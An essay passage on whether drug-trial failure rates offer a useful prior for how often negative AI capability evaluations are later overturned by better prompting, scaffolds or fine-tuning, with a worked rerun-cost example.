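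Many failed drugs don't work at any dose, because the molecule misses its target or the target doesn't matter to the disease. A language model, by contrast, usually has some chance of succeeding at a task, and evaluators have to decide how high that chance must be before they credit the model with the ability. McFadyen and colleagues required two successes in five attempts. A small improvement in the set-up can raise many tasks above such a threshold at once. This again suggests that negative results are wrong more often for AI than for drugs, at least on tasks just beyond what a model has already done. Failures on tasks far beyond that, or on tasks that depend on facts the model never learned, are probably as hard to reverse as those of a drug that doesn't work at any dose.

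Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill, so the share of negative results overturned by retests that use it should be calculated separately. Otherwise, under-elicitation will look more common than it is. The elaborate scaffolds on public leaderboards are an intermediate case, because they don't change the model but may supply some of the knowledge the task was meant to test.

New methods can also overturn an old result. When GPT-3 and PaLM first failed the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, asking a model to write out its reasoning was not yet standard practice. They did fail when asked directly, but the conclusion that they couldn't do the tasks was overturned once somebody tried a better prompt. Drugs can benefit from later inventions too, but xanomeline's developers took decades to add trospium, while the first CORE-Bench result for Opus 4.5 lasted about a week. The share of AI failures that are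 overturned therefore needs to be measured within a set time, such as a month or two years, and the drug record has no natural equivalent.

### The case for and against a drug prior

The best argument for using the drug rate is that it is probably a minimum for AI evaluations. Drug companies spend years and tens of millions of dollars choosing a dose, and a regulator with no stake in the product reviews their work. Even so, uncertainty about the dose was a factor in about one in six of the FDA's refusals. AI evaluators put in far less effort. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the others, and it described the results as reasonable lower bounds. If careful drug companies with so much money at stake often leave the dose unsettled, hurried AI evaluators probably get the set-up wrong at least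 as often.

The drug record also includes well-documented cases of drugs that failed again when retested, such as solanezumab and gantenerumab. AI researchers have less reason to publish the result when a new scaffold doesn't help, so someone who knows only the AI cases could easily conclude that almost any failure will disappear with enough effort. A prior from medicine would correct for that.

The case against applying the one-in-six figure to AI is that it would present a guess as a measurement. The figure counts refusals that involved doubts about the dose, not failed trials that would have succeeded with a better dose. The argument that the figure is a minimum rests on comparing how often people make set-up mistakes in the two fields. But a mistake produces a false negative only if the drug or model could have succeeded, and that probability may be very different for drugs and AI models.

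Evaluators also have little need to borrow the drug figure. Suppose they start with a prior of 16%, weighted as ten observations, then rerun 20 randomly chosen failures with a better scaffold, and nine succeed. Their estimate rises to 35%, and the drug figure now has only a third of the weight. At about $2 a task, the price of the CORE-Bench run, these reruns would cost about $40. The failures would have to come from several benchmarks, because 20 with a common cause would be much weaker evidence.

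The case against using drug failures as a prior seems stronger when evaluators can still run the model. If its developer has withdrawn it or allows only the original test, evaluators have only a prior to rely on. Even then, reruns of similar models on similar tasks are a closer comparison than drug failures.
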